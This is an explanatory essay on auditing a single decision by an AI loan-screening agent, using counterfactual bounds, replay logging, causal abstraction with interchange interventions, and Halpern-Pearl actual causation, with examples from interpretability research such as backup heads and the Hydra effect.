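*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) proves that an analyst needs to consider only a finite number of response types if each observed variable has finitely many values. A response type is a function from causes to outcomes, which Balke and Pearl used to group background factors. Limiting the analysis to these types preserves all the counterfactual probabilities, and the result holds for any causal diagram without loops.

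For each variable that a hidden factor affects, we count the functions from that variable's known causes to its values. The product of these counts is the number of types the hidden factor has. If it affects only the screener's answer, it has four types, as before. Suppose the bank's memory of earlier dealings with the applicant affects the screener's answer, and those dealings also influenced what she wrote on the form. The hidden factor then has 2 × 4 = 8 types, because it also determines which of the two words she writes.

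The next step is to find the smallest and largest values of the counterfactual probability among all distributions over types that reproduce the data. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim prove that these bounds are tight, so no method could narrow them without more data or assumptions. For the loan screener with a router that doesn't read the form, the bounds are 0.43 and 0.86. With several hidden factors, the calculation involves products of unknown probabilities and can take exponentially long.

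They therefore also provide an approximation, which puts a prior on the probabilities of the types and samples from the posterior. They tested it on four problems. In one, they simulated 1,000 observations of two yes-or-no variables with an unrestricted hidden common cause, and bounded the probability that Y would be 1 if X were 1 and 0 if X were 0. The method gave a range from 0 to 0.68, which matches the known optimal bounds. The true value was 0.19. In another, the variables had ten values each and the data included some experiments. The range was 0.49 to 0.85, and the true value was 0.64.

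An auditor who uses this method should report the whole range between the bounds. A 95% interval may be narrower than the bounds even with unlimited data, but the extra precision comes from the prior, because the data fit every value within the bounds equally well. The bounds also depend on the causal diagram, so if the router reads the form and the diagram omits this, the correct answer may lie outside the bounds.

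### Hidden states that change during the run

An agent's memory may change as the agent works on an application over several rounds. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) studies a medical problem with a similar structure. A woman died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to cover regular scans, and a court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if the insurer had covered them. The state of her disease in each six-month period is hidden, and scans give imperfect information about it.

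They assume that we know how likely each scan result is for each state of the disease, and how likely the disease is to move from one state to another. They also assume that the mechanism is the same in every period, with separate and independent noise for the scans and the disease. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Sample 100 possible histories of the disease from the posterior, given the patient's records.
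2. For each history, express the probability of survival with regular scans in terms of the unknown couplings, which describe how the same patient's disease would have developed under different conditions.
3. Find the couplings that make the average probability of survival as low and as high as possible.

They apply this to two patients. The first had a negative scan, then no scans, and died without a diagnosis. The upper and lower bounds on her probability of survival with regular scans were within about 10 percentage points of each other and always above 0.85. Assuming counterfactual stability reduced the gap to about 5 points, and assuming that better care never makes a patient worse reduced it to about 1.

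The second patient had the same history, except that doctors found invasive cancer one period before she died. In the model, a patient with this diagnosis has about a 1% chance of dying in the next period, compared with 15% for someone with undiagnosed invasive cancer. Her death despite treatment therefore suggests that her cancer was aggressive, and the lower bound on her probability of survival is close to 0. A simulation that ignored the records gave both patients a survival probability close to 1, because few people die of breast cancer in any five-year period. An auditor who restarts an agent with an empty memory and new random draws also ignores the evidence from the original run.

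Averaging can remove this uncertainty. *A Counterfactual Analysis of the Dishonest Casino* (2024) studies how much a casino wins by secretly switching to a loaded die. As the number of periods grows without limit, the average of these winnings becomes identified, but any finite sequence of rolls gives only bounds.

### When the probabilities are estimates

Haugh and Singal treat the model's probabilities as known. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows for errors in estimating them. In a Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. Lally and colleagues use recorded runs to estimate a confidence interval for each transition probability. They then derive formulas for counterfactual bounds that cover every process within these intervals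 and every structural causal model that satisfies their assumptions.

Without assumptions such as counterfactual stability or counterfactual monotonicity, the bounds on counterfactual probabilities tend to be very wide and may run from 0 to 1. Under counterfactual monotonicity, observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual than in a fresh run, and can't make other outcomes that were possible more likely.

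In one test, an agent moved through a simulated grid towards a goal, and the true expected reward of the policy under study was 333. With exact transition probabilities, the lower and upper bounds averaged 249 and 387. With probabilities estimated from 10,000 runs, they were 183 and 398, and with a million runs, they were 241 and 389. Unlimited data would still leave the gap between 249 and 387, because the mechanism would still be unknown.

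Lally and colleagues also looked for the fewest actions an agent would have had to change to guarantee a better expected result. In one run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire on most counterfactual paths, and changing two would have taken the agent to the goal on more than 60% of them. They compared their policies with others that assume Gumbel noise, evaluating both under the least favourable mechanism. On Frozen Lake, a standard task, their policies had an average worst-case reward of 34.6, compared with −4.8 for the Gumbel-based ones.

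The loan example shows that the guarantees depend on the assumptions. If we treat the denial rates as exact, the formulas put the applicant's probability of approval between 0.43 and 0.60. This range includes the correct answer for the first system of versions, but not for the second, where it is 0.86. In the second system, a version that denies the part-time form is less likely to deny the full-time form, which monotonicity rules out. The method also requires a record of the full state at each step, so it isn't suitable for an agent with unlogged memory.

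### Written reasoning as a partial record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token goes back into the network, so the text is both an intermediate step in producing the answer and evidence about how the model reached it. But the text doesn't record the sampler's draws or the activations. And if a model writes "part-time income is unstable" before denying a loan, that doesn't establish that this consideration decided the outcome, because the model might have denied the loan without it.

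The auditor can test the sentence by resampling from that point. She keeps the reasoning before the sentence, replaces the sentence with another, and lets the model continue many times with new random draws. She also lets it continue many times from the original sentence, then compares the answers. For example, the model might deny the loan in 90% of continuations from the original sentence and 50% from the replacement.

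These figures estimate interventional distributions for runs that begin in the same way as this one. They are more specific to the applicant's case than the overall denial rates, because the first part of the reasoning stays the same. But each continuation uses new draws, so it belongs to a new unit. Even with the original sentence, the model approves the loan in 10% of continuations, although the applicant's run ended in a denial. Similarly, in the favourite-colour example from Chatzi and colleagues, a rerun from the unchanged word "blue" may end differently.

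Resampling does put bounds on the probability of what would have happened in the original run. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the previous section's formula for two possible answers gives a probability of approval between 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. If every continuation from the original sentence had ended in a denial, the applicant's denial would have given no information about the later draws, and the probability would be exactly 0.50. These calculations assume that the auditor uses the same version of the model, with the same instructions and other hidden state.

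Some services show only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. The auditor then can't resample from a particular sentence, because she doesn't have the tokens that came before it. A summary may be evidence about the hidden reasoning, but if she replaces the original text with it, she changes the model's input.

### What to log

To make the applicant's decision replayable, the bank would need to keep:

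- the complete input to each model call, including instructions, retrieved passages, memory and tool descriptions,
- the weights, the sampling code and its settings, and the generator state for each token,
- the code for the router, the search and the rest of the agent's loop,
- all tool calls and results, with snapshots of any data that a changed form might cause the tools to read, and
- the numerical setup, including the batch, or routines whose results don't depend on the batch.

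An unchanged replay should first reproduce the denial and any reasoning token for token. If the edited run then calls a tool that has no snapshot, the replay can't continue past that point without an assumption about the tool's result.

If some of these records are missing, she may still be able to make a weaker claim:

| What the auditor has | What she can say about the applicant's full-time form |
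|---|---|
| All the records above | "The model would have approved it" or "The model would have denied it" |
| Everything except the generator states | A probability that depends on the sampler's rule, such as 0.43 for the threshold rule |
| The three versions and their shares of the traffic, but no record of which one ran | 0.43 in the first system, 0.86 in the second |
| Only the denial rates at the time of the decision | Between 0.43 and 0.86 |
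| Only access to the current service | The approval rate if she applies again now, which is 0.60 if nothing has changed |

If the auditor has access only to the current service, she can't calculate even the range from 0.43 to 0.86 unless she has reason to think the denial rates are the same as on the day of the decision. If the bank has replaced the versions and kept no figures for the old ones, running the new ones more times won't give her the old rates.

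## Which internal variables can a causal claim about one output name?

Suppose the bank kept every record, so the auditor can replay the denial and read every activation the model computed. The loan officer says the model denied the application because it "took the applicant to be unreliable". The log contains millions of numbers, each identified by its position in the network and none labelled "unreliable". The auditor has to work out which of them, if any, the officer's claim is about.

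### A true model that explains too little

If we treat each neuron as a variable, the network is already a structural causal model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) accept in *Causal Abstraction* that, in this sense, we know all the low-level causal facts about a deep learning model.

With a replay, the auditor might establish that the model would have approved the loan if neuron 2,113 in layer 17 had been 0.8 lower. This counterfactual would be true of the applicant's case, but it wouldn't help the applicant, who doesn't know what the neuron responds to, or a regulator who wants to know how the model treats part-time workers. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab similarly argue that anyone can walk through a network's operations step by step, but that this doesn't answer questions such as whether the model treats all groups fairly.

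Assigning one concept to each neuron usually doesn't work, because trained networks tend to spread a concept over many neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. Suppose a network represents reliability as r and income as m, and two neurons hold n₁ = r + m and n₂ = r − m. Changing n₁ alone changes both r and m. To change r without changing m, an auditor has to move both neurons by the same amount. The variable r equals (n₁ + n₂)/2, which no single neuron holds.

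### A simple model and a map

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. The low-level model L is the network. The high-level model H has a few variables that people can understand. A map τ translates the network's activations into values of those variables, and a second map ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

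τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention first and then run the simple model with it. H is an abstraction of L only if both routes lead to the same result.

At temperature 0, the loan model denies a form if D = A + B is above 0. The part-time form gave A = 0.60 and B = 0.25. The officer's claim suggests a simple model with one intermediate variable, in which the employment line determines whether the applicant counts as unreliable, and unreliable applicants are denied. Suppose τ translates A as "unreliable" whenever it is above 0. If the auditor sets A to its full-time value of −0.30, the loan model approves the loan, as the simple model predicts. If she sets A to −0.10, τ still gives "reliable", so the simple model predicts approval, but D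 is 0.15 and the loan model denies the loan, so the condition fails.

Moving the threshold from 0 to −0.25 solves the problem for this form, but a form with a different value of B needs a different threshold. Adding a second intermediate variable for the information in B would make the high-level model more accurate but more complex.

### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers can't test every possible intervention, so they mostly use interchange interventions. These combine activation patching with a matching swap in the high-level model. The Stanford researchers illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers and has a hidden layer of three neurons, L1, L2 and L3. Their hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get an intermediate sum, S₁, and then adds the third. To test whether L3 holds S₁, they

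1. run the high-level model on [1, 3, 5], which gives S₁ = 4 and an output of 9,
2. run it on [4, 5, 6], which gives S₁ = 9 and an output of 15,
3. go back to [1, 3, 5] and replace S₁ with 9, so that the output becomes 9 + 5 = 14, and
4. copy L3 from the network's run on [4, 5, 6] into its run on [1, 3, 5], and check whether the network also outputs 14.

The test is informative because 14 is not the correct sum for either input. If L3 held only the first number, the network would output 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, and if the network didn't use L3, it would still output 9. An output of 14 is one piece of evidence that L3 plays the role of S₁. If the two models agree for every pair of inputs, S₁ is a causal abstraction of L3.

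Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the proportion of swaps on which they agree. With N pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

IIA = (1/N) Σ 1[network(b, L3 from s) = high-level model(b, S₁ from s)]

A network can have perfect accuracy on ordinary inputs and a much lower IIA, because it may compute the right answers differently from the causal model.

If a concept is spread over several neurons, researchers have to find the right combination before they can swap its value. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the activations, swaps values in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe its use on a small network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches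 and then compares the two results. In the trained network, researchers couldn't find these intermediate results in any set of neurons, but they could find them after a rotation.

### What an average accuracy means for one applicant

Suppose the auditor finds a variable for "unreliable" with an IIA of 90%. The officer's claim about the applicant could still have less than a 90% chance of being correct, because the failures may be concentrated in cases like hers. If a fifth of the swaps were on part-time forms that the model had denied, the accuracy could be 60% for those and 97.5% for the rest.

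A high average can also be easy to achieve. Suppose 80% of the swaps don't change the high-level model's answer. If that model matches the network on unedited forms, even a component that never affects the output will have an IIA of 80%. The auditor therefore needs to know the IIA on the other 20% of swaps.

She can make the swap on the applicant's own form instead of relying on the average. If the high-level model predicts an approval and the network still denies the loan, the simple account is wrong about this case, even if the average is 99%. If both approve, the account has passed one test. She should repeat the swap with values from several "reliable" forms, since two values with the same label can lead to different answers, as −0.30 and −0.10 did for A.

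When the high-level model and the network disagree, it may be unclear whether the network made a mistake or used a different rule. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that nearly always compares pairs of objects correctly. But for one pair of unlike objects, it enters the state it normally has for matching objects and gives the wrong answer. We could say that this state misrepresents the pair, or we could write a more complicated high-level model that includes an exception for this pair and fits the network perfectly. Strictly speaking, the network implements the complicated model. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler one may still be the better explanation, for example if it makes better predictions about new cases.

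The applicant might care whether the model classified her as unreliable by mistake or applied a rule that classifies all part-time teachers as unreliable. Both explanations could fit the activations in her run, so the auditor would have to look at other teachers' applications to choose between them.

### Many explanations with a perfect score

Even an IIA of 100% doesn't show that an explanation is unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to list their possible explanations. In its main example, a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons learns XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

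They searched in two ways. In one, they listed every part of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 such circuits. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, so that the gates' values always matched the activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. In the other search, they started from two algorithms:

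- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

A search for places in the network that could hold the intermediate steps of these two algorithms found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm.

Suppose both inputs are 1, so the output is 0. In the first algorithm, the output is 0 because "not (A and B)" is false, while in the second it is 0 because "only A" and "only B" are both false. These explanations refer to different intermediate variables, and each passes all its swap tests.

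The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decrease was no longer significant after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

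These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two overlapping sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. They acknowledge that large language models may behave differently from toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

The results don't invalidate counterfactuals about particular activations, since all the explanations describe the same program. But the auditor can't conclude from a perfect IIA that she has found the one algorithm by which the network reached its answer.

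### Maps that fit almost any network

The choice of map can make the problem worse. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the map may be, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

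- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output can result from some setting of the activations.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps whose values come from actual inputs or from earlier swaps. If every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can work like a lookup table, identifying the input from the pattern and assigning the value the algorithm's variable would have for that input. After a swap, the map can produce a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm's logic, and the network may do something quite different.

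Sutter and colleagues also tested this with trainable maps. One of their tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. They tried to align the algorithm with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100% even for models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

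With linear maps, the largest model's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose roughly in step with its performance and came close to 100% only at the end of training. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps had much lower IIA in the third layer than in earlier ones, but non-linear maps were almost perfect in every layer. Researchers might therefore disagree about whether the intermediate results are still present in the third layer, depending on which kind of map they used.

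However, on the same task, none of the maps got much above 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object into its intermediate variable. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

If the auditor uses a very flexible map to find "unreliable" in the loan model, a perfect score is weak evidence that the model computed any such variable. She could run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the search scores equally well there, the map's flexibility explains the score.

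### Restrict the maps, add criteria, or accept several explanations

One response is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can read linear information fairly easily, so the network is more likely to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues, however, cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they admit that they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy.

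Restricting the maps removes the most artificial explanations but still leaves more than one. Méloux and colleagues assigned logic gates to neurons and sets of neurons without elaborate transformations, and still found thousands of explanations.

Another response is to demand more of an explanation than a high IIA. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing it against several criteria, including whether the parts it leaves out have no effect. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough, because they found that sparsity didn't single out one explanation in their networks. They also doubt that we should reject a completely different explanation just because it has one more node.

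A small experiment in the blog post *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* supports this advice. It used a normal run and a run with a corrupted input. The first test copied a circuit's activations from the normal run into the corrupted one to see whether the correct output returned. The second copied them from the corrupted run into the normal one to see whether the correct output disappeared. Several circuits had perfect scores on both tests. The other two tests made the same swaps with everything outside the circuit, and one circuit scored highest on these. But versions of this circuit with the same neurons and different connections remained tied on all four tests.

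Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the result of Sutter and colleagues and are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that one can find in it using some map. But they think an implementation explains little unless it generalises, meaning that it predicts what the system will do in new cases. Maps with perfect scores don't always generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low.

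Geiger, Harding and Icard make an exception for cases where we want to explain only a narrowly defined behaviour of one system at one time. In such cases, they find it hard to see what more we could demand than a causal abstraction. I think this exception covers the auditor, who wants to explain a single denial, only if she describes the variable by its position in the network. If she calls it "unreliable", she is also making a claim about other forms. If the same internal state appears whenever a form mentions a night shift, however good the applicant's payment record, "unreliable" was the wrong name for it in this case too.

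They also give three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property, which suggest how she could test the name:

- The state carries information about the property. It should distinguish forms with missed payments from forms without them, including kinds of evidence she didn't use to find the state.
- The network uses this information for the task. Swapping in the value from a reliable applicant's form should make approval more likely, and should do so on this applicant's form if the claim is about her.
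- The state can be wrong. A misleading form from a reliable person should be able to produce it.

She also has to decide what "unreliable" means. It could mean that someone is likely to miss payments or to lose their job, and the evidence might support only one of these.

The last response is to accept that there may be several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. A bank that only wants to know which edits would turn denials into approvals can use any explanation that correctly predicts those edits. Having several explanations is less satisfactory for an applicant who wants to contest the reason for her denial, because one may cite her reliability and another her income.

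### Edits that no input could produce

A swap can put the network into a state that no input produces, and the auditor's combination of A = −0.30 with B = 0.25 may be such a state. The counterfactual about those values still holds, but she runs into difficulty when she uses it to explain how the network reached the original denial.

To see why, suppose that on actual forms A and B are always both positive or both negative, and that the network really computes

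D = 3.4 × B − 2 × (1 if A and B have opposite signs, otherwise 0)

The part-time form gives D = 0.85 and the full-time form gives −0.37, so the network denies the first and approves the second. The second term is 0 for both forms, so the whole difference in D comes from B. But if the auditor replaces only A, the signs no longer match and D falls to −1.15. The network then approves the loan because her edit activated a mechanism that stays inactive on every actual form. She might wrongly conclude that "part-time" led to the denial through A.

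Something like this may have happened in real experiments. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that patching part of a layer's activations can activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. According to Méloux and colleagues, part of the reply from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues was that the resulting explanations still allow researchers to predict and control the model. This is a good defence if prediction and control are the aim, but it doesn't establish which pathway was active in a particular run.

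*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of intervention methods often produce activations that diverge from the network's natural ones. One reason is that some features usually rise and fall together, so replacing only one with its value from another run can produce an unnatural pair, even though each value is normal. The paper also proposes a change to the training objective that keeps edited states closer to natural ones, and reports that it can improve results on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks.

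*reward-lens*, a software library for studying models that score answers, includes a check for unnatural edits. *reward-lens* (2026) describes how it estimates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of a component's activations on ordinary inputs, and then measures how far an edited activation a is from the mean:

distance = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The library measures each edit by its Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlations into account, and flags any distance above 2. Suppose A and B have means of 0, standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2, and a correlation of 0.9. The part-time form then has a distance of about 1.5 and the full-time form about 0.8, but the swapped combination has a distance of about 4.5. The auditor would have to measure A and B together to notice this, because both values would pass if she treated them as separate components.

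The library then classifies a flagged edit as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the original difference in scores, and as pernicious otherwise. This rule can be too strict. If D is A + B, as in the original example, there is no dormant mechanism. Yet replacing A changes D by 0.90, out of a difference of 1.26 between the two forms, so the library would classify the edit as pernicious. A flag is a reason to test further, but doesn't by itself show that the effect is spurious.

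The most direct further test is to look for actual forms on which A changes and B stays nearly the same. If there are none, the auditor can still claim that the model would have approved the loan if A had been −0.30, but she has much less support for the claim that the word "part-time" led to the denial through A.

### Assumptions that papers don't state

A researcher has to assume several things to get from "this swap changed the answer" to "this variable explains the answer". In a 2026 position paper, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu list the assumptions behind common methods. For activation patching, the assumptions include that the components under study account for all the causal pathways, that the patch doesn't activate dormant pathways, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. For causal abstraction, they include that the search for a map found a genuine correspondence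 rather than a statistical artefact.

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability researchers rarely state their identification assumptions. They say researchers instead report a validation measure, such as the size of a patch's effect or the IIA, as if it established the causal claim. Their audit checks whether researchers state what their claims depend on, whereas Joshi and colleagues' audit compared the wording of claims with the methods behind them.

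Lin and Liu began with ten papers, which one person coded. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them partially. Five papers used a validation measure in place of such assumptions, three did so in part, and two, both about the failures of existing methods, kept measures and assumptions clearly separate.

Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and again found none with a dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers used a validation measure as a substitute, depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements between the coders. The stricter count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders and all three on causal abstraction, but only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu suggest that debates about misleading patches have made researchers in that area more careful.

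The larger audit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. We wouldn't expect an abstract to include a section on assumptions, so the result of 0 out of 30 is weak evidence about the papers themselves. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The ten papers are better evidence on this point because the coder searched the main text, but Lin and Liu chose them deliberately and don't claim they represent the field.

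Their recommendation doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They want authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false. They recognise that this could become boilerplate. But the list would be quite specific for a claim about one applicant. The auditor would have to say which map she used, which others she tried, whether her swap produced a natural state, and whether the result holds with values from other forms.

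### Do two runs need a theory of several worlds?

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* objects to the whole framework because an interchange intervention takes a value from one run and puts it into another, whereas Pearl's do-operator changes a single world. The post therefore recommends a formalism that represents several worlds directly.

For a deterministic network, this doesn't seem necessary. Once the adding network has processed [4, 5, 6], the activation at L3 is a number, and copying it into the run on [1, 3, 5] is an ordinary intervention that sets L3 to that number. Structural causal models can also describe this procedure as a nested counterfactual, which is the output for one input with L3 at the value it would have had for another. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that causal mediation analysis, which separates direct from indirect effects, already uses such swaps, citing work by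 Pearl from 2001.

The relation between the worlds matters more when the runs include random draws. Suppose the auditor takes an activation from the middle of the model's written reasoning about a full-time form and puts it into the applicant's run. The activation depends on the tokens the sampler drew for the full-time form, so she has to decide whether the full-time run should reuse the applicant's draws or make new ones. A twin network with an extra world can represent either choice. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) defines a joint probability distribution over the factual and counterfactual worlds that can make them independent, synchronised, or anything in between. It doesn't allow events in one world to cause events in the other, but this is compatible with interchange interventions because the researcher copies the value from one run to the other.

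The post's other objection, which is more relevant to the loan officer, is that structural causal models require us to choose the variables first, but we don't know what the meaningful units in a language model are. They may be spread over many neurons. The post mentions causal spaces, which define effects on events without a fixed list of variables. An auditor who used causal spaces would still have to say which events inside the network count as taking the applicant to be unreliable.

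## What caused the output when several things were each enough?

Suppose a second applicant's form lists both "part-time" and a past default, meaning a loan she failed to repay. The bank runs the model at temperature 0 and keeps every record, so the auditor can replay the decision with any line changed. As before, the model denies a form if D, the score of "deny" minus the score of "approve", is above 0.

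| Employment | Past default | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| part-time | yes | 2.11 | deny |
| full-time | yes | 0.85 | deny |
| part-time | no | 0.85 | deny |
| full-time | no | −0.41 | approve |

Changing "part-time" to "full-time" doesn't reverse the denial, and neither does removing the default. Lawyers often use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. By this test, neither fact caused the denial, even though the model approves the same form when both are changed. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

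Each replay gives a correct counterfactual, so more replays won't solve the problem. The auditor lacks a rule for inferring causes from counterfactuals.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The best-known rule comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. It exists in three versions, and most recent work uses the last, which Halpern published in 2015 as the "modified" definition. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, state it as three conditions. In a given unit u, the fact or set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if:

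- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- AC2: There are other values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have happened if X had been x′ and W had kept its actual values.
- AC3: No smaller part of X satisfies AC2.

For an outcome Y = y, AC2 requires Y_x′w(u) ≠ y, where w is the actual value of W, a set of variables called the contingency. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test.

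"Part-time" alone fails AC2, because the model still denies the full-time form whether or not we hold the default at its actual value. The default alone fails in the same way. The two facts together pass AC2 with an empty contingency, because the model approves a full-time form with no default. The pair also satisfies AC3, since neither fact passes AC2 alone. So the pair is the cause of the denial, and each fact is part of the cause.

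Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, get the same result for a forest that burns down after a lightning strike and an arson attack, when either would have been enough. They contrast it with a forest that burns only if both happen. There, each event is a cause by itself, because removing either one prevents the fire. The loan model has the same two possibilities:

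| Rule for denial | Smallest sets of facts that guarantee it | Actual causes |
|---|---|---|
| Either fact is enough | "part-time"; the default | The pair |
| Both facts are needed | The pair | "part-time"; the default |

The middle column shows which facts would keep the answer at "deny" regardless of the rest of the form. An applicant who wants to know what she would have had to change needs the last column.

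Under the earlier versions of the definition, "part-time" and the default are each a cause. Those versions allow the contingency to take values it didn't actually have, subject to some further restrictions. The auditor may therefore suppose there was no default, in which case the employment line makes the difference between denial and approval. Both verdicts rest on the same four rows of the first table, so printing the table gives the applicant all the information in either verdict.

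Woydt and colleagues also report a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the total number of variables in the cause and its contingency. Each of the two facts gets 1/2. If ten facts had each been enough, each would get 1/10.

### When a backup takes over

Halpern and Pass explain the contingency with David Lewis's example of what is called preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's throw is just as accurate and would have shattered the bottle a moment later. Most people say that Suzy's throw was the cause and Billy's wasn't, even though the bottle would have shattered if Suzy had not thrown.

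Their model has variables for who throws and also for whose rock hits:

- Suzy's rock hits if she throws.
- Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock doesn't hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays intact, so her throw satisfies AC2. Billy's throw doesn't, because it would make a difference only if we supposed that Suzy's rock missed, when it actually hit.

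A network can have the same structure. Suppose the loan model has a main component M that switches on when it reads "part-time", and a backup B that switches on when the form says "part-time" but M is off. Either one adds 1.26 to D. The first applicant's form, which lists no default, gives:

| What the auditor does | M | B | D | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | on | off | 0.85 | deny |
| Turns M off | off | on | 0.85 | deny |
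| Turns M off and holds B off | off | off | −0.41 | approve |
| Changes the word to "full-time" | off | off | −0.41 | approve |

An auditor who only turned M off would conclude that it played no part in the denial. The third row shows that M was an actual cause, with B as the contingency. In practice, she patches M while overwriting B with its activation from the original run. The word "part-time" is a cause even by the but-for test, because both components depend on it. A fact on the form can therefore pass the but-for test even when the component that carried its influence does not.

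Holding variables at their actual values also separates the different ways one variable affects an output. Halpern and Pass imagine a lender whose decisions depend on gender in two ways, through salary and through a perception that men are less reliable. Changing the gender while keeping the perceived reliability at its actual value shows the effect of gender through salary alone.

The verdict about Suzy depends on including variables for whose rock hit. Without them, the model contains only two throws and a bottle that shatters if anybody throws. This is the same structure as the forest fire, so the two throws together become the cause. Critics see this as a weakness of the definition, since a modeller can change the answer by adding a variable. A modeller has less freedom with a network than with a story about rocks, because the log records whether B was off. An auditor who knows this and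 omits it leaves out a relevant fact. She still has to choose how to group neurons into components like M and B, which is the problem discussed in the previous section.

### What experiments on single components miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research has inherited these problems. Researchers usually change one component at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. If two components are each enough to produce the output, removing either one leaves it unchanged, so the search finds neither.

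Measuring scores instead of answers avoids this problem only in some cases. Removing "part-time" from the second applicant's form leaves the denial in place but lowers D from 2.11 to 0.85. Mueller accepts that effects in networks often add up in this way, and that each component can then be discovered. But effects can also saturate. Suppose both facts act through a neuron that either one alone can drive to its maximum, so that D is 0.85 with either or both. Removing just one then leaves D unchanged. Even without full saturation, researchers typically set a threshold and drop every component with a smaller effect, so a component with a weak effect appears to have none.

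It is unclear how common this is. Mueller points to evidence that trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, such as engineers being able to remove many of their weights with little loss of performance. But he says that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

There is direct evidence of preemption, and Mueller cites two cases from 2023. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied which attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) supply the name when the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. When they disabled the heads that normally supply the name, other heads, which they called backup heads, supplied it instead. Thomas McGrath and colleagues disabled whole attention layers in a language model and found that a later layer compensated. They named this the Hydra effect.

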